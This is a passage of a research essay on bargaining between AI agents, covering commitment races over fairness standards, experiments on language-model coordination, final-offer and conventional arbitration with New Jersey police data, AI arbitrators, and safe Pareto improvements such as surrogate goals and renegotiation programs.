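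Telling the models of 2024 to follow a given standard worked poorly. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o produced such a division about 17 per cent of the time and the other models almost never did. A developer who wanted a model to follow a particular standard would need more than a sentence in its prompt. Singh's program recommends settlements to both sides and adjusts each recommendation to make their gains more similar, because Nash's solution often leaves those gains far apart. This makes the standard explicit, but Singh chose it, and another designer could choose a different one.

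### Matching answers without talking

Models may be able to agree without sharing an idea of fairness if the same answer stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players earn a reward only if they pick the same answer. Each model was given each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

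The models matched each other about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions and clearly less often on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. Models from the same family matched much more often than mixed groups did. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised their scores to the human level or above.

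None of the players in these games had a stake in which answer won, so the results don't show whether the models would still match under a conflict of interest, which weakened focal points among people. Aharon and colleagues also used a game with some conflict, in which two players separately assign each disc on a board to one player or the other, and both incur a penalty if they disagree. The obvious convention is to give each disc to the nearer player. The researchers paired models with the recorded choices of university students.

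| Model and prompt | Model's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B, ordinary prompt | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B, greedy prompt | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B, ordinary prompt | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-20B, greedy prompt | 25.3 | 15.0 |

The larger model played much like a scripted player that follows the convention. The smaller model, from the same developer, earned the same for itself but left the students far worse off. Prompting a model to be greedy lowered the payoffs on both sides. The students' moves were fixed, so a greedy model could not scare them into conceding, and the game doesn't show how a student who adapted would have done.

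Even if two models give the same answer, neither necessarily knew the other would. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer told five reasoning models from different companies that they would earn a point for each other model that gave exactly the same answer. The 75 prompts asked for things ranging from a number between 1 and 10 to a surprising word. The writer thought the models understood the task, but a commenter replied that the matching answers looked like a shared bias, because the models were not reasoning about one another.

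A shared bias is enough when nobody gains by departing from it. But if A can gain by insisting on Kalai–Smorodinsky, it stays with Nash only if it expects B to hold firm, so it needs to predict B's behavior reliably. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, models that had information about their counterpart's preferences represented them accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better terms. Current models may therefore be poor at exploiting what they know about each other, which would slow a race over standards for as long as that weakness lasted.

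### An experiment that would test the argument

No published experiment seems to have compared language models' answers to a bargaining problem where the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, is a useful starting point. In it, models negotiate over items that each side values differently, and the choice of model is treated as a move in a larger game. Two companies would face that game when deciding which model to send to a negotiation.

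A test of the shared-training argument could use the 100 hours and vary the number that B can use, since a single answer can't identify a rule. The table gives B's hours under three standards, and A gets the rest. (The design and figures are illustrative.)

| Hours B can use | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal hours of work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 44.4 | 40 |
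| 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 16.7 | 10 |

The first row is the symmetric case, which can't separate the standards. The last row detects a model that answers "half" out of habit, because that answer would give B 30 hours that B can't use. The researchers should also present the problem in unfamiliar settings, with land or medicine in place of computer time, so that the models can't recall a textbook answer. Translating it into several languages would show whether the standard depends on which part of the training text the model draws on.

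Each model would answer as an outsider, as A's representative and as B's. If the models agreed as outsiders but not as representatives, they would share a standard but stop applying it when they had a client, as the subjects in the motorcycle case did to a lesser degree. Running the same test on openly available models before and after their later training would directly check the claim about pretraining. Some copies should also be trained further to increase their own payoff.

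Next, models from different developers would play each other, with pairs of copies as a comparison. Both models would submit claims at the same moment and get nothing if the claims totaled more than 100 hours. Before claiming, each model would predict the other's claim, and only some would be told which model they faced. This would distinguish a model that matches because it understands the other from one that matches by shared habit.

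Finally, some models would meet a counterpart that had announced a binding commitment to the other standard. If too many of them gave way, agreement in the earlier stages would do little to stop the race. Under the thresholds given above for graduated acceptance, at most a third of Bs can give way if the shared standard is Nash, and at most a fifth of As if it is Kalai–Smorodinsky. The habit of accepting a dollar in the Ultimatum game suggests that some models would give way.

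The results would hold only for the versions tested. On Affonso's figures, a firm that switched from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would have seen cooperation drop from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent.

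## Arbitration when fairness claims conflict

If A and B can't find a standard that both hold, they can agree beforehand to accept an arbitrator's ruling, and each can go on believing that its own solution is the fair one. Unlike the mechanisms that parties run themselves, an arbitrator can weigh the facts of a case, and may also control the thing in dispute. For example, whoever schedules the shared computer could carry out a ruling without asking either side again.

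In the game over standards, A gained by holding the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard because B might adapt to it. Under arbitration, A's standard affects the result only if it influences the arbitrator or helps A get a sympathetic arbitrator.

### Conventional and final-offer arbitration

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator may impose any outcome, while in final-offer arbitration they must choose one party's offer unchanged. Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration in 1966 because critics thought conventional arbitrators tended to split the difference. If an arbitrator always awards the midpoint, and A asks for all 100 hours while B asks for the 50 it can use, A gets 75, which is more than even Kalai–Smorodinsky would give it. Each side also has a reason not to concede during negotiations, in case the arbitrator starts from its latest offer. Critics call this the chilling effect.

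Conventional arbitrators may not be so mechanical. Bazerman and Farber, in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, found that arbitrators relied on the facts of the case as well as the offers, and gave the offers less weight when they were far apart. But Bloom, in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, found that arbitrators tended to split the difference and showed little sign of using the facts systematically, though much of the variation in their decisions remained unexplained. Even a partial compromise rewards a greedy claim. If the midpoint counts for a quarter of the award, A gains about 4 hours by claiming 100 instead of 66.7.

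Final-offer arbitration discourages extreme offers because the arbitrator can reject them outright. Major League Baseball has used it for salaries since the 1970s, and the United States has used it for some disputed medical bills since 2022. Australia made it the default for disputes between digital platforms and news outlets in 2021, and the head of the country's competition regulator said the method's main advantage was that "it stops ambit claims", meaning inflated opening demands.

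The two kinds of arbitration lead to different outcomes only if the parties are unsure what the arbitrator considers fair. The economist Vincent Crawford pointed out that if both sides know the arbitrator considers 58.3 fair, neither will settle for less than it would get by waiting for the ruling. Under either kind, they agree on 58.3 or the arbitrator imposes it.

### How far apart the final offers are

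Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, and Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out what the parties should offer when they know only how likely the arbitrator is to consider each possible settlement fair.

Measure every offer by the share it gives A. A offers a, B offers a smaller share b, and the arbitrator picks whichever is closer to the share he or she privately considers fair. B's offer therefore wins if that share is below the midpoint, m = (a + b)/2. Let F(m) be the probability of this, and let f be the density of the arbitrator's possible views, which measures how concentrated they are around each point. If both sides are risk-neutral, A wants the largest possible value of

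b·F(m) + a·(1 − F(m)),

and B wants the smallest.

If A raises its offer by a small amount, it gets that much more whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F(m). But the midpoint moves up by half as much, so A also loses some cases it would have won, each at a cost of a − b. A's best offer balances the two:

1 − F(m) = (a − b)·f(m)/2.

The same reasoning for B gives

F(m) = (a − b)·f(m)/2.

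The right-hand sides are equal, so F(m) must be one half. The midpoint of the offers is then the median of the arbitrator's possible views, and the gap between the offers is 1/f(m). For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density at the mean is 1/(σ√(2π)), so

a − b = σ√(2π) ≈ 2.5σ,

and the offers are about 1.25σ above and below the mean.

In the 100-unit example, suppose the arbitrator's view is normally distributed around 58.3, halfway between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. (These figures are illustrative.)

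| Standard deviation | A's offer | B's offer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6 | 57.1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 55.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| 6.65 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 8 | 68.4 | 50.0 | 18.4 |

With a standard deviation of 4, arbitration narrows the original gap of 16.7 to about 10. At 6.65 each side offers exactly what its favourite solution recommends, and beyond that arbitration pushes them further apart than their own standards did. (In the last row the formula would give a gap of 20, with B offering A less than 50 hours. B can't use more than 50 itself, so it stops there.)

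The offers don't converge unless the arbitrator's view is certain, but the parties lose the advantage of committing first. Whenever A gets at least 50 hours, any hour that A gains is one that B loses, so Brams and Merrill treat the contest as a zero-sum game. If the arbitrator's view has a standard deviation of 4 hours, A averages at least 58.3 by offering 63.3, whatever B does. If B knows that A is bound to offer 66.7, B's best reply leaves A with an average of 57.8. If A is bound to offer 80, B offers 50 and wins 95 per cent of the time, so A averages 51.4. In the Ultimatum game, by contrast, a player known to be committed to a greedy demand got 9 dollars out of 10.

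### What is left to race over

Suppose arbitration costs each side the equivalent of 3 hours. A then prefers any settlement above 55.3 to a hearing, and B prefers any that gives A less than 61.3. They can still race to commit to a demand inside this range, but only 6 hours are at stake, and a clash leaves each of them 3 hours worse off on average. Cheaper arbitration narrows the range, but it also gives them less reason to settle.

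If the parties dislike risk, uncertainty about the ruling encourages them to settle by widening the range of settlements both prefer to arbitration. Farber showed that it also moves their final offers apart, which makes the award more extreme if they don't settle. Final-offer arbitration is also somewhat riskier than conventional arbitration. If the standard deviation of the ruling is 4 hours, a conventional award is typically about 4 hours from the mean, while a final-offer award is always 5 hours from it.

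Optimism can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to a hearing, since people tend to predict rulings in their own favour. Bazerman and Farber report in a separate paper that bargainers on average gave their own offer a 68 per cent chance of being chosen. If A and B were both this optimistic, avoiding a hearing would have to save each of them about 1.8 hours in costs before any settlement looked better to both.

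### Police pay in New Jersey

New Jersey's police may not strike, and since 1977 the state has required police unions and local governments that can't agree on pay to go to arbitration. At first this meant final-offer arbitration unless both sides chose the conventional kind. Arbitrators from one panel heard both kinds of case, so Ashenfelter and Bloom could compare them in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1983). The offers and awards in this table are average percentage increases in pay.

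| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' final offer | 5.01 | 6.51 | 5.70 |
| Unions' final offer | 7.14 | 8.29 | 8.54 |
| Final-offer award | 6.63 | 7.57 | 8.10 |
| Conventional award | 6.55 | 8.59 | 8.26 |
| Final-offer cases won by the union | 68% | 65% | 73% |
| Negotiations that went to arbitration | 49% | 34% | 30% |

The unions' record made some people doubt that the arbitrators were impartial. Ashenfelter and Bloom tested this by using the conventional awards as evidence of what arbitrators thought fair. They found that the unions won final-offer cases about as often as they would have if the same arbitrators had chosen whichever offer was closer to the award they thought fair. In 1980 the arbitrators' average view was a rise of about 8.3 per cent, close to what the unions asked for and far above what the employers offered. The unions won more cases because they asked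 for less than they could have. The researchers found no sign that arbitrators weighed the two sides' offers differently in 1979 and 1980. The 1978 data didn't fit the closer-offer rule, and they attributed this to confusion in the law's first year.

The final offers were closer together than the formula predicts. Ashenfelter and Bloom's estimates of the standard deviation of the arbitrators' views ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points, which implies gaps of 3.7 to 6.8 points, but the average gaps were between 1.8 and 2.8 points. One likely reason is that unions were averse to risk, as Ashenfelter and Bloom suspected, and so made more moderate offers. Another is that the estimates include differences between cases that the parties could see, so the parties may have known more about their own arbitrator's view than the estimates suggest.

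The share of negotiations that went to arbitration fell from 49 to 30 per cent in two years, which fits the idea that parties settle more often as they learn what arbitrators think. Ashenfelter and Bloom still expected at least a quarter of negotiations to keep ending in arbitration. Bloom found, in *The Effect of Final-Offer Arbitration on the Salaries of Municipal Police Officers*, that arbitrated salaries did not differ significantly from negotiated ones.

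In 1996 New Jersey made conventional arbitration the default. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, estimated a model from 586 final-offer cases between 1978 and 1995, then used it to simulate how the conventional cases of 1996 to 2000 would have gone under the old final-offer rules. The gap between the two sides' offers was more than twice as wide under conventional arbitration, so Stevens was right that the final-offer rule restrains demands. Kong and colleagues also estimate that the information arbitrators got from the offers was less than half as precise under conventional arbitration as under the old rules.

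Conventional awards nevertheless came closer to the ideal wage, with an average squared error of 0.06 against 0.21, because the arbitrators could choose a wage between the two offers. The study defines the ideal wage as the one that would best serve the public interest under state law. Nobody observes that wage, so the comparison depends on the model, including its assumption that conventional arbitrators award exactly what they think best. If arbitrators split the difference, as Bloom's results suggest, the advantage would be smaller. The switch doesn't seem to have discouraged settlement, since the number of awards changed little.

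### Laboratory evidence on settlement

Field studies struggle to isolate the effect of an arbitration rule because the disputes and the arbitrators also vary. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990), in *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, kept the distribution of arbitrators' fair awards the same under each system. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the 1992 journal version reported that pairs failed to settle at least as often under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, put the difference at 10 percentage points, and report gaps of 5 to 7 points and of 12 points in later experiments.

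Pairs in the 1990 study had far fewer disputes when no arbitrator was available and failing to agree left them with nothing. Arbitration makes it safer to hold out, so two agents who can turn to an arbitrator may disagree more often than two who would lose everything. In a commitment race, more frequent disputes are acceptable as long as hearings are cheap, because an arbitrated dispute costs only the fees, while a clash between committed agents can destroy what they are fighting over.

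Dorobiala and colleagues think the timing of the offers explains much of the difference between the two systems. In most earlier experiments, the parties had to stop negotiating before submitting their final offers. Under the American Arbitration Association's default rules, they exchange offers two weeks before the hearing and can keep talking. The researchers tested both versions with one player knowing more than the other about the likely award. Compared with conventional arbitration, disputes under final-offer arbitration were 15 points more common when talks ended before the offers and 4 points less common when talks came after them. Agents that adopt final-offer arbitration should therefore leave time to negotiate after exchanging offers.

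Researchers have also tried to make the offers converge. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, a later paper by Brams and Merrill, combines the two systems. If the arbitrator's view lies between the offers, the closer offer wins. Otherwise, the arbitrator imposes that view. In theory, both sides then offer the median, which would be 58.3 in the 100-unit example. But *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, Dickinson's laboratory study of all three systems, found the most disputes under the combined one.

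### The contest over who decides

The calculations so far take the distribution of the arbitrator's views as given. If A can propose an arbitrator known to favour Kalai–Smorodinsky and B can propose one known to favour Nash, then by Crawford's argument choosing between the arbitrators is the same as choosing between 66.7 and 50. This repeats their dispute over mechanisms, and committing first is again an advantage.

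Drawing the arbitrator at random removes that advantage. If the pool is split evenly between the two views, A averages 58.3 hours and B 41.7, compared with 41.7 and 29.2 in a clash under graduated acceptance. The parties only have to agree on the pool, without agreeing on a standard or persuading any arbitrator to give up his.

In New Jersey, a state commission picks seven names at random from a panel of about 60. Each side may strike three and ranks the other four, and the commission appoints the arbitrator with the best combined ranking. If both sides know how each candidate leans, each strikes the three least favourable to it, which leaves the median of the seven. This protects both sides from an extreme arbitrator, because when the panel's views have a standard deviation of 4 hours, the median of seven has a standard deviation of only about 1.8 hours.

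Striking does not protect the parties against a biased panel. Suppose A fills 60 per cent of the panel with people who favour Kalai–Smorodinsky. A random draw would pick one of them 60 per cent of the time, but striking does so about 71 per cent of the time, because the majority on the list decides. A's average rises to 60.0 hours under a random draw and to 61.8 with striking. An agent that would have raced to lock in a standard now has a reason to influence who joins the panel. This is slower and more visible than changing its own code, and the other side can do the same.

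Wanting to be hired again can also keep arbitrators even-handed. Ashenfelter and Bloom noted that in New Jersey both sides pay the fees and have a say in the appointment, so an arbitrator who favours one side may lose future work. The incentive weakens when only one side expects to use arbitration again. Kong and colleagues note that people have raised such concerns about disputes between individuals and large corporations, where one party knows the process better or has more resources. A company whose agents appear in thousands of cases would have the same advantage over somebody who appears once.

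Like agreeing on a mechanism early, choosing the arbitrator before the dispute is known works because neither side yet knows which candidate would favour it. This doesn't help two agents who have never met, unless both have already accepted a standing body that takes cases from anyone.

### Framing the question and enforcing the answer

A party can also try to influence the arbitrator's decision through the wording of the question. B would like to ask how many hours each side should have, and A would like to ask how much of each side's work should get done, because each question leads toward the answer that side prefers. If B had the whole machine last year, it will ask how many hours it should give up, which makes last year's arrangement the baseline.

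New Jersey law lists what arbitrators must consider, including comparable wages, the cost of living and the effect on taxpayers, but doesn't set how much each should count. Ashenfelter and Bloom couldn't find a stable rule behind the awards. Arbitrators seemed to narrow the pay differences between towns in 1978 and 1980 but widen them in 1979, and people they talked to described arbitrators as "following the herd". The system still settled pay disputes every year, so arbitration can work without a consistent theory of fairness. But a vague list also leaves room for advocacy. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2005), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, found that parties without expert representatives did worse. By the last three years of the final-offer system, both sides had expert representatives in 84 per cent of cases.

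A and B could limit the contest over framing by agreeing in advance on a standard form for the question and letting each side add a statement of equal length. If they use final-offer arbitration, they could also require each side to make a single offer covering everything in dispute, as New Jersey did for economic issues, so that neither side gains by choosing how to split the dispute.

Awards are harder to enforce when no court can make the parties comply. New Jersey's towns and unions obey awards because the law requires them to. If nobody can make A comply, A will reject any award that gives it less than it could get by fighting. The parties can put the disputed resource under the arbitrator's control beforehand, for example by letting the arbitrator run the computer's schedule. They can also post a deposit that the loser forfeits by refusing to comply. Neither method works for things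 that can't be handed over, such as a promise not to attack.

A may also refuse arbitration from the start because it has already committed to demanding 66.7. B could then treat the expected ruling as its fairness standard and use graduated acceptance, accepting A's demand with a probability just under 58.3/66.7, or 87 per cent. A would average slightly less than 58.3, so it would gain nothing by refusing arbitration. This again requires both sides to expect about the same ruling. If A's honest estimate is 62 and B's is 55, they waste some hours, but they disagree about a prediction that they could check against past awards.

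### AI systems as arbitrators

In 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its decisions. Such cases usually have a contract that sets out what each side owes. A and B have no contract choosing between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, so an AI arbitrator would have to supply its own standard.

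If two software agents can both run an AI arbitrator on the same file, they can see its ruling before the hearing. This is Crawford's case of a known arbitrator, and they can settle at once and save the cost of the hearing. But they can also run every candidate before they agree on one. Parties choosing a human arbitrator have to guess from past awards, while A could test a hundred models on the dispute itself and propose the one that gives it the most. Choosing the arbitrator early or at random therefore matters more with AI systems than with people.

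The next difficulty is that a party could rehearse its case against an AI arbitrator. The models that Hosseini and Khanna tested changed their answers when the researchers reworded the prompt. If newer systems are still this sensitive, a party with a copy of the arbitrator can try thousands of versions of its submission and send the one that does best. The side with more computing power would then win more often, whatever the merits. Human arbitrators can be swayed too, but a party can't test thousands of versions on them first.

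The parties also have to trust whoever built and runs the system. A model's developer may be on one side of the dispute or may have trained one side's negotiating agent. Affonso's finding that cooperation varies by developer gives some reason to care which company's model arbitrates.

The parties could guard against some of this by agreeing on a pool of models from different developers, recording the exact versions, and drawing one only after both submissions are final. Rehearsing against the whole pool is harder than rehearsing against one model, though still possible. Taking the median ruling of several models would reduce the effect of a single odd answer. Like striking names, however, it would not correct a bias that most of the models share, and models trained on much the same text may well share one.

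They could also test a candidate by giving it the same dispute twice with the names swapped, so that A is now the one with 50 hours of work. An impartial arbitrator would swap the awards too, and a model that didn't would be unfit. The test wouldn't work on a human arbitrator, who would remember the first hearing. But an arbitrator that always applies Nash would pass, and so would one that always applies Kalai–Smorodinsky. A and B can therefore use the test to detect favouritism towards a party, but not to decide which standard the arbitrator ought to hold.

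## Commitments that need no shared standard

Meta-bargaining, focal points, norms and arbitration all try to bring A and B to a single division of the 100 hours. A safe Pareto improvement lets them keep disagreeing. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Usually each agent demands what it would have demanded anyway, but they replace a harmful conflict with a less harmful one.

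### Keeping the demands and changing the fight

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can send an army to demand the desert or keep its army at home to defend its borders. Each government leaves this choice to a commission of experts and can't predict what the two commissions will do.

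The countries could also send only their leaders to make demands. By default neither would, because a country with an army can invade one without an army. But the two governments can agree to forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash between the leaders as being as bad as war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | With armies | Payoffs the commissions act on, leaders only | What the countries get, leaders only |
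|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should choose the same way. If their choices would have led to war, the two leaders quarrel instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. Neither government has to estimate the risk of war or decide who deserves the desert. In the symmetric equilibrium, for instance, each commission makes a demand one time in four, and the agreement raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1.

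Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government's instructions must also depend on the other's. Otherwise, Bobbesia could send an army against Aliceland's leader.

An ordinary compromise requires more of the parties than a safe Pareto improvement does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss over who swerves. Both drivers can keep that belief and still accept a safe Pareto improvement, because a driver who expects to win the old game can expect to win the new one too.

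### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can make such a change alone. Oesterheld had the idea of surrogate goals in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. They work as follows:

1. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.
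2. Bob gives the agent an additional goal, which is to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent cares about this as much as about the advertisements.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn the money. This costs her the same, and the agent gives in just as often.
4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200, the advertisements would cost him $300, and the agent gives in to four threats in ten. An ordinary threat then costs him $260 on average, and a threat to burn money costs him $80. Alice gets her way and pays to carry out a threat equally often in both cases, so the change doesn't harm her.

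If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice is indifferent between them and may still choose the advertisements. Bob can make the agent slightly more concerned about the burned money, or slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. The second option changes how the agent treats people who don't know about the surrogate goal. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the goal.

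Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Before changing anything, they measured how often each model gave in to the ordinary threat. They then measured how often it gave in to the surrogate threat under each method of giving it the goal.

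A prompt explaining surrogate goals worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired response) did much better and came closest to the original behaviour, with a method using three separate prompts close behind. The first prompt detects a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and the third asks the model to respond to the rewritten version, which leaves out the fact that the surrogate threat is harmless to the model's user.

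The three-prompt method also had the smallest side effects. The researchers used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had started to prevent money from being burned in general. The method shifted responses by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuned models and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the model answered without reasoning first.

The experiment used models of the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation and had no live threatener who could choose between the two threats. It shows that developers can build the required behaviour, at least in simple cases, but not that threateners would respond as intended. Even if they did, Alice would have the same reason as before to commit to a threat early, because a surrogate goal only reduces the harm done when a threat fails.

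### Renegotiation programs

A and B could also agree to simulate their conflict. They would bargain as they would have anyway, and if they failed to agree, they would accept the outcome of a simulated fight instead of having a real one. This is a form of renegotiation, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study in programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a default, which is the program its owner would otherwise have used. It then takes these steps:

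1. If the other program can't renegotiate, play the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what would happen if both defaults played each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, name a deal that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the other program names the same deal, carry it out. If not, carry out the default outcome.

DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. If both assistants name the third slot as the improvement on having no meeting, both principals get 1.

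But renegotiation works only if both programs name the same improvement. Suppose A demands 66.7 hours, B demands 50, and a clash leaves both with nothing. If A names a 62.5/37.5 split as the improvement and B names 54.2/45.8, renegotiation fails, they still get nothing, and they now race over improvements instead of fairness standards.

### A floor under both sides

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program specify a set of acceptable deals, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an efficient deal from the overlap. They argue that the players have no reason to fight over this rule, because each could get the same results under a different rule by changing its set.

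Suppose A and B have accepted that A should get between 50 and 66.7 hours, the range between their two standards. A can add to its set every deal that gives B exactly 33.3 hours and A at least 50. B can add every deal that gives A exactly 50 hours and B at least 33.3. The sets now share one deal, which gives A 50 hours and B 33.3.

A loses nothing by making this offer, because B gets only what it would have got by conceding. If B was going to concede, it has no reason to hold out for the fallback. If A also offered deals that gave B 40 hours, some programs in B's position would stop conceding to get them. A makes the offer only to programs with which it would otherwise do worse, so the fallback doesn't replace a better deal.

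Under the theorem's assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well with these extra deals in its set as without them. If both include them, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In the example, A is guaranteed at least 50 hours and B at least 33.3, which leaves 16.7 in dispute. These guarantees exceed the averages of 41.7 and 29.2 hours from a clash under graduated acceptance. They also equal the payoffs under Armstrong's rule, which gives each side what the other thinks is fair for it.

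The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. But the theorem's guarantee depends on which deals are possible, not on what the agents demand. If A may ask for any number of hours, the efficient deals include one that gives A all 100, and B's floor drops from 33.3 to zero. A's floor stays at 50, because B can't use more than 50 hours. Protecting B therefore requires A to accept that 66.7 is the most it can reasonably ask for, which is still an agreement about fairness, though a much smaller one than agreeing on a standard.

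DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the floor can't be raised in general. When two players' interests partly conflict, the players can always hold beliefs under which neither does better than the floor, even if their programs renegotiate repeatedly.

### What the guarantee assumes

The programs must be able to read each other's code exactly, and both players must know all the payoffs and submit their programs at the same time. A player that expects to do equally well with a larger or a smaller set of acceptable deals must choose the larger.

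The players must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In particular, if A adds the fallback deals to its set, B must not respond by removing deals that A prefers to them. DiGiovanni and colleagues think this is plausible because the added deals give B nothing beyond what it could have had by conceding.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists reasons to doubt this. B may know that A uses safe Pareto improvements but not the details of A's program, and may bargain harder against everyone who uses them. The published algorithm also offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation, so it needs reworking. The group's unpublished work suggests that the central argument still holds if one side commits before the other, which is the case that matters most for commitment races, but the group has not yet checked this carefully.

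### When cheaper conflict raises demands

Safe Pareto improvements make everyone better off if the agents' original demands stay the same. But agents may demand more if they expect a clash to do them less harm. The next table repeats the game over standards, once with strict refusal and once with the floor replacing the clash. A's payoff comes first, and the figures are illustrative.

| | B locks in Nash | B locks in Kalai–Smorodinsky |
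|---|---|---|
| A locks in Nash | 50, 50 | 58.3, 41.7 |
| A locks in Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50, 33.3 | 66.7, 33.3 |

A now never does worse by insisting on Kalai–Smorodinsky, and B never does worse by insisting on Nash. Without the floor, insisting was worth the risk only if more than 75 per cent of A's counterparts, or more than 67 per cent of B's, would adapt. With the floor, any chance of meeting an adaptable counterpart is enough.

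With the floor, both sides waste 16.7 hours in every meeting if they always insist. In the earlier equilibrium under strict refusal, they chose their standards at random, clashed once in 35 meetings, and wasted 2.9 hours on average. The floor would therefore make both sides worse off if they always insisted. If they insisted as rarely as before, it would cut the average waste to about half an hour.

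The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two conditions to prevent this. An agent satisfies participation independence if it demands the same amount as it would if its counterpart had refused to take part in the improvement. The counterpart then can't weaken its position by taking part. An agent satisfies foreknowledge independence if it demands the same amount as it would if it had known, before choosing its demand, that the counterpart would refuse.

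Suppose A locks in Kalai–Smorodinsky because it relies on the floor, and demands 66.7 hours from everyone. A satisfies participation independence because it makes the same demand whether or not B takes part. But if A would have locked in Nash had it known that B would refuse the floor, A violates foreknowledge independence. If B holds Nash and refuses the floor, both get nothing, but they would have had 50 hours each if A had not relied on the floor.

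The group hasn't settled whether agents need to satisfy foreknowledge independence. The table gives a reason to want it, since A and B could satisfy participation independence and still each choose the more demanding standard before they meet.

Under foreknowledge independence, the race over standards continues, but the players lose less in each clash. If A gained by committing to Kalai–Smorodinsky first, A still gains by doing so.

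### Checking what the other side would have done

To test either condition, B has to know what A would have demanded in circumstances that never arose. DiGiovanni's Clippy faced the same difficulty when Friendly promised not to raise its demands. Programs with fully readable code might be able to show what they would have demanded.

A surrogate goal might avoid the problem. If Bob adopts the goal first and then leaves all bargaining to the agent, Alice only has to verify that the agent has the goal and the authority to bargain. The agent dislikes the burned money as much as a real injury, so it has no reason to take greater risks. If Bob fixes his demands first, knowing that he will adopt the goal later, he has less at stake and may demand too much. The agenda suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

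Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that rest on promises whose violation anyone watching the game could detect. A simple example is a promise never to use a particular weapon. Players can also promise to base their actions in the real game on the moves they announce in a token game, where the moves mean nothing in themselves.

Their 2026 paper adds payments between the players. In its version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver can also concede, which gives the other 8 and itself nothing, so it would never do this by default. The drivers announce "dare" or "swerve" and promise to produce the following results.

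| Announcements | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the promises |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

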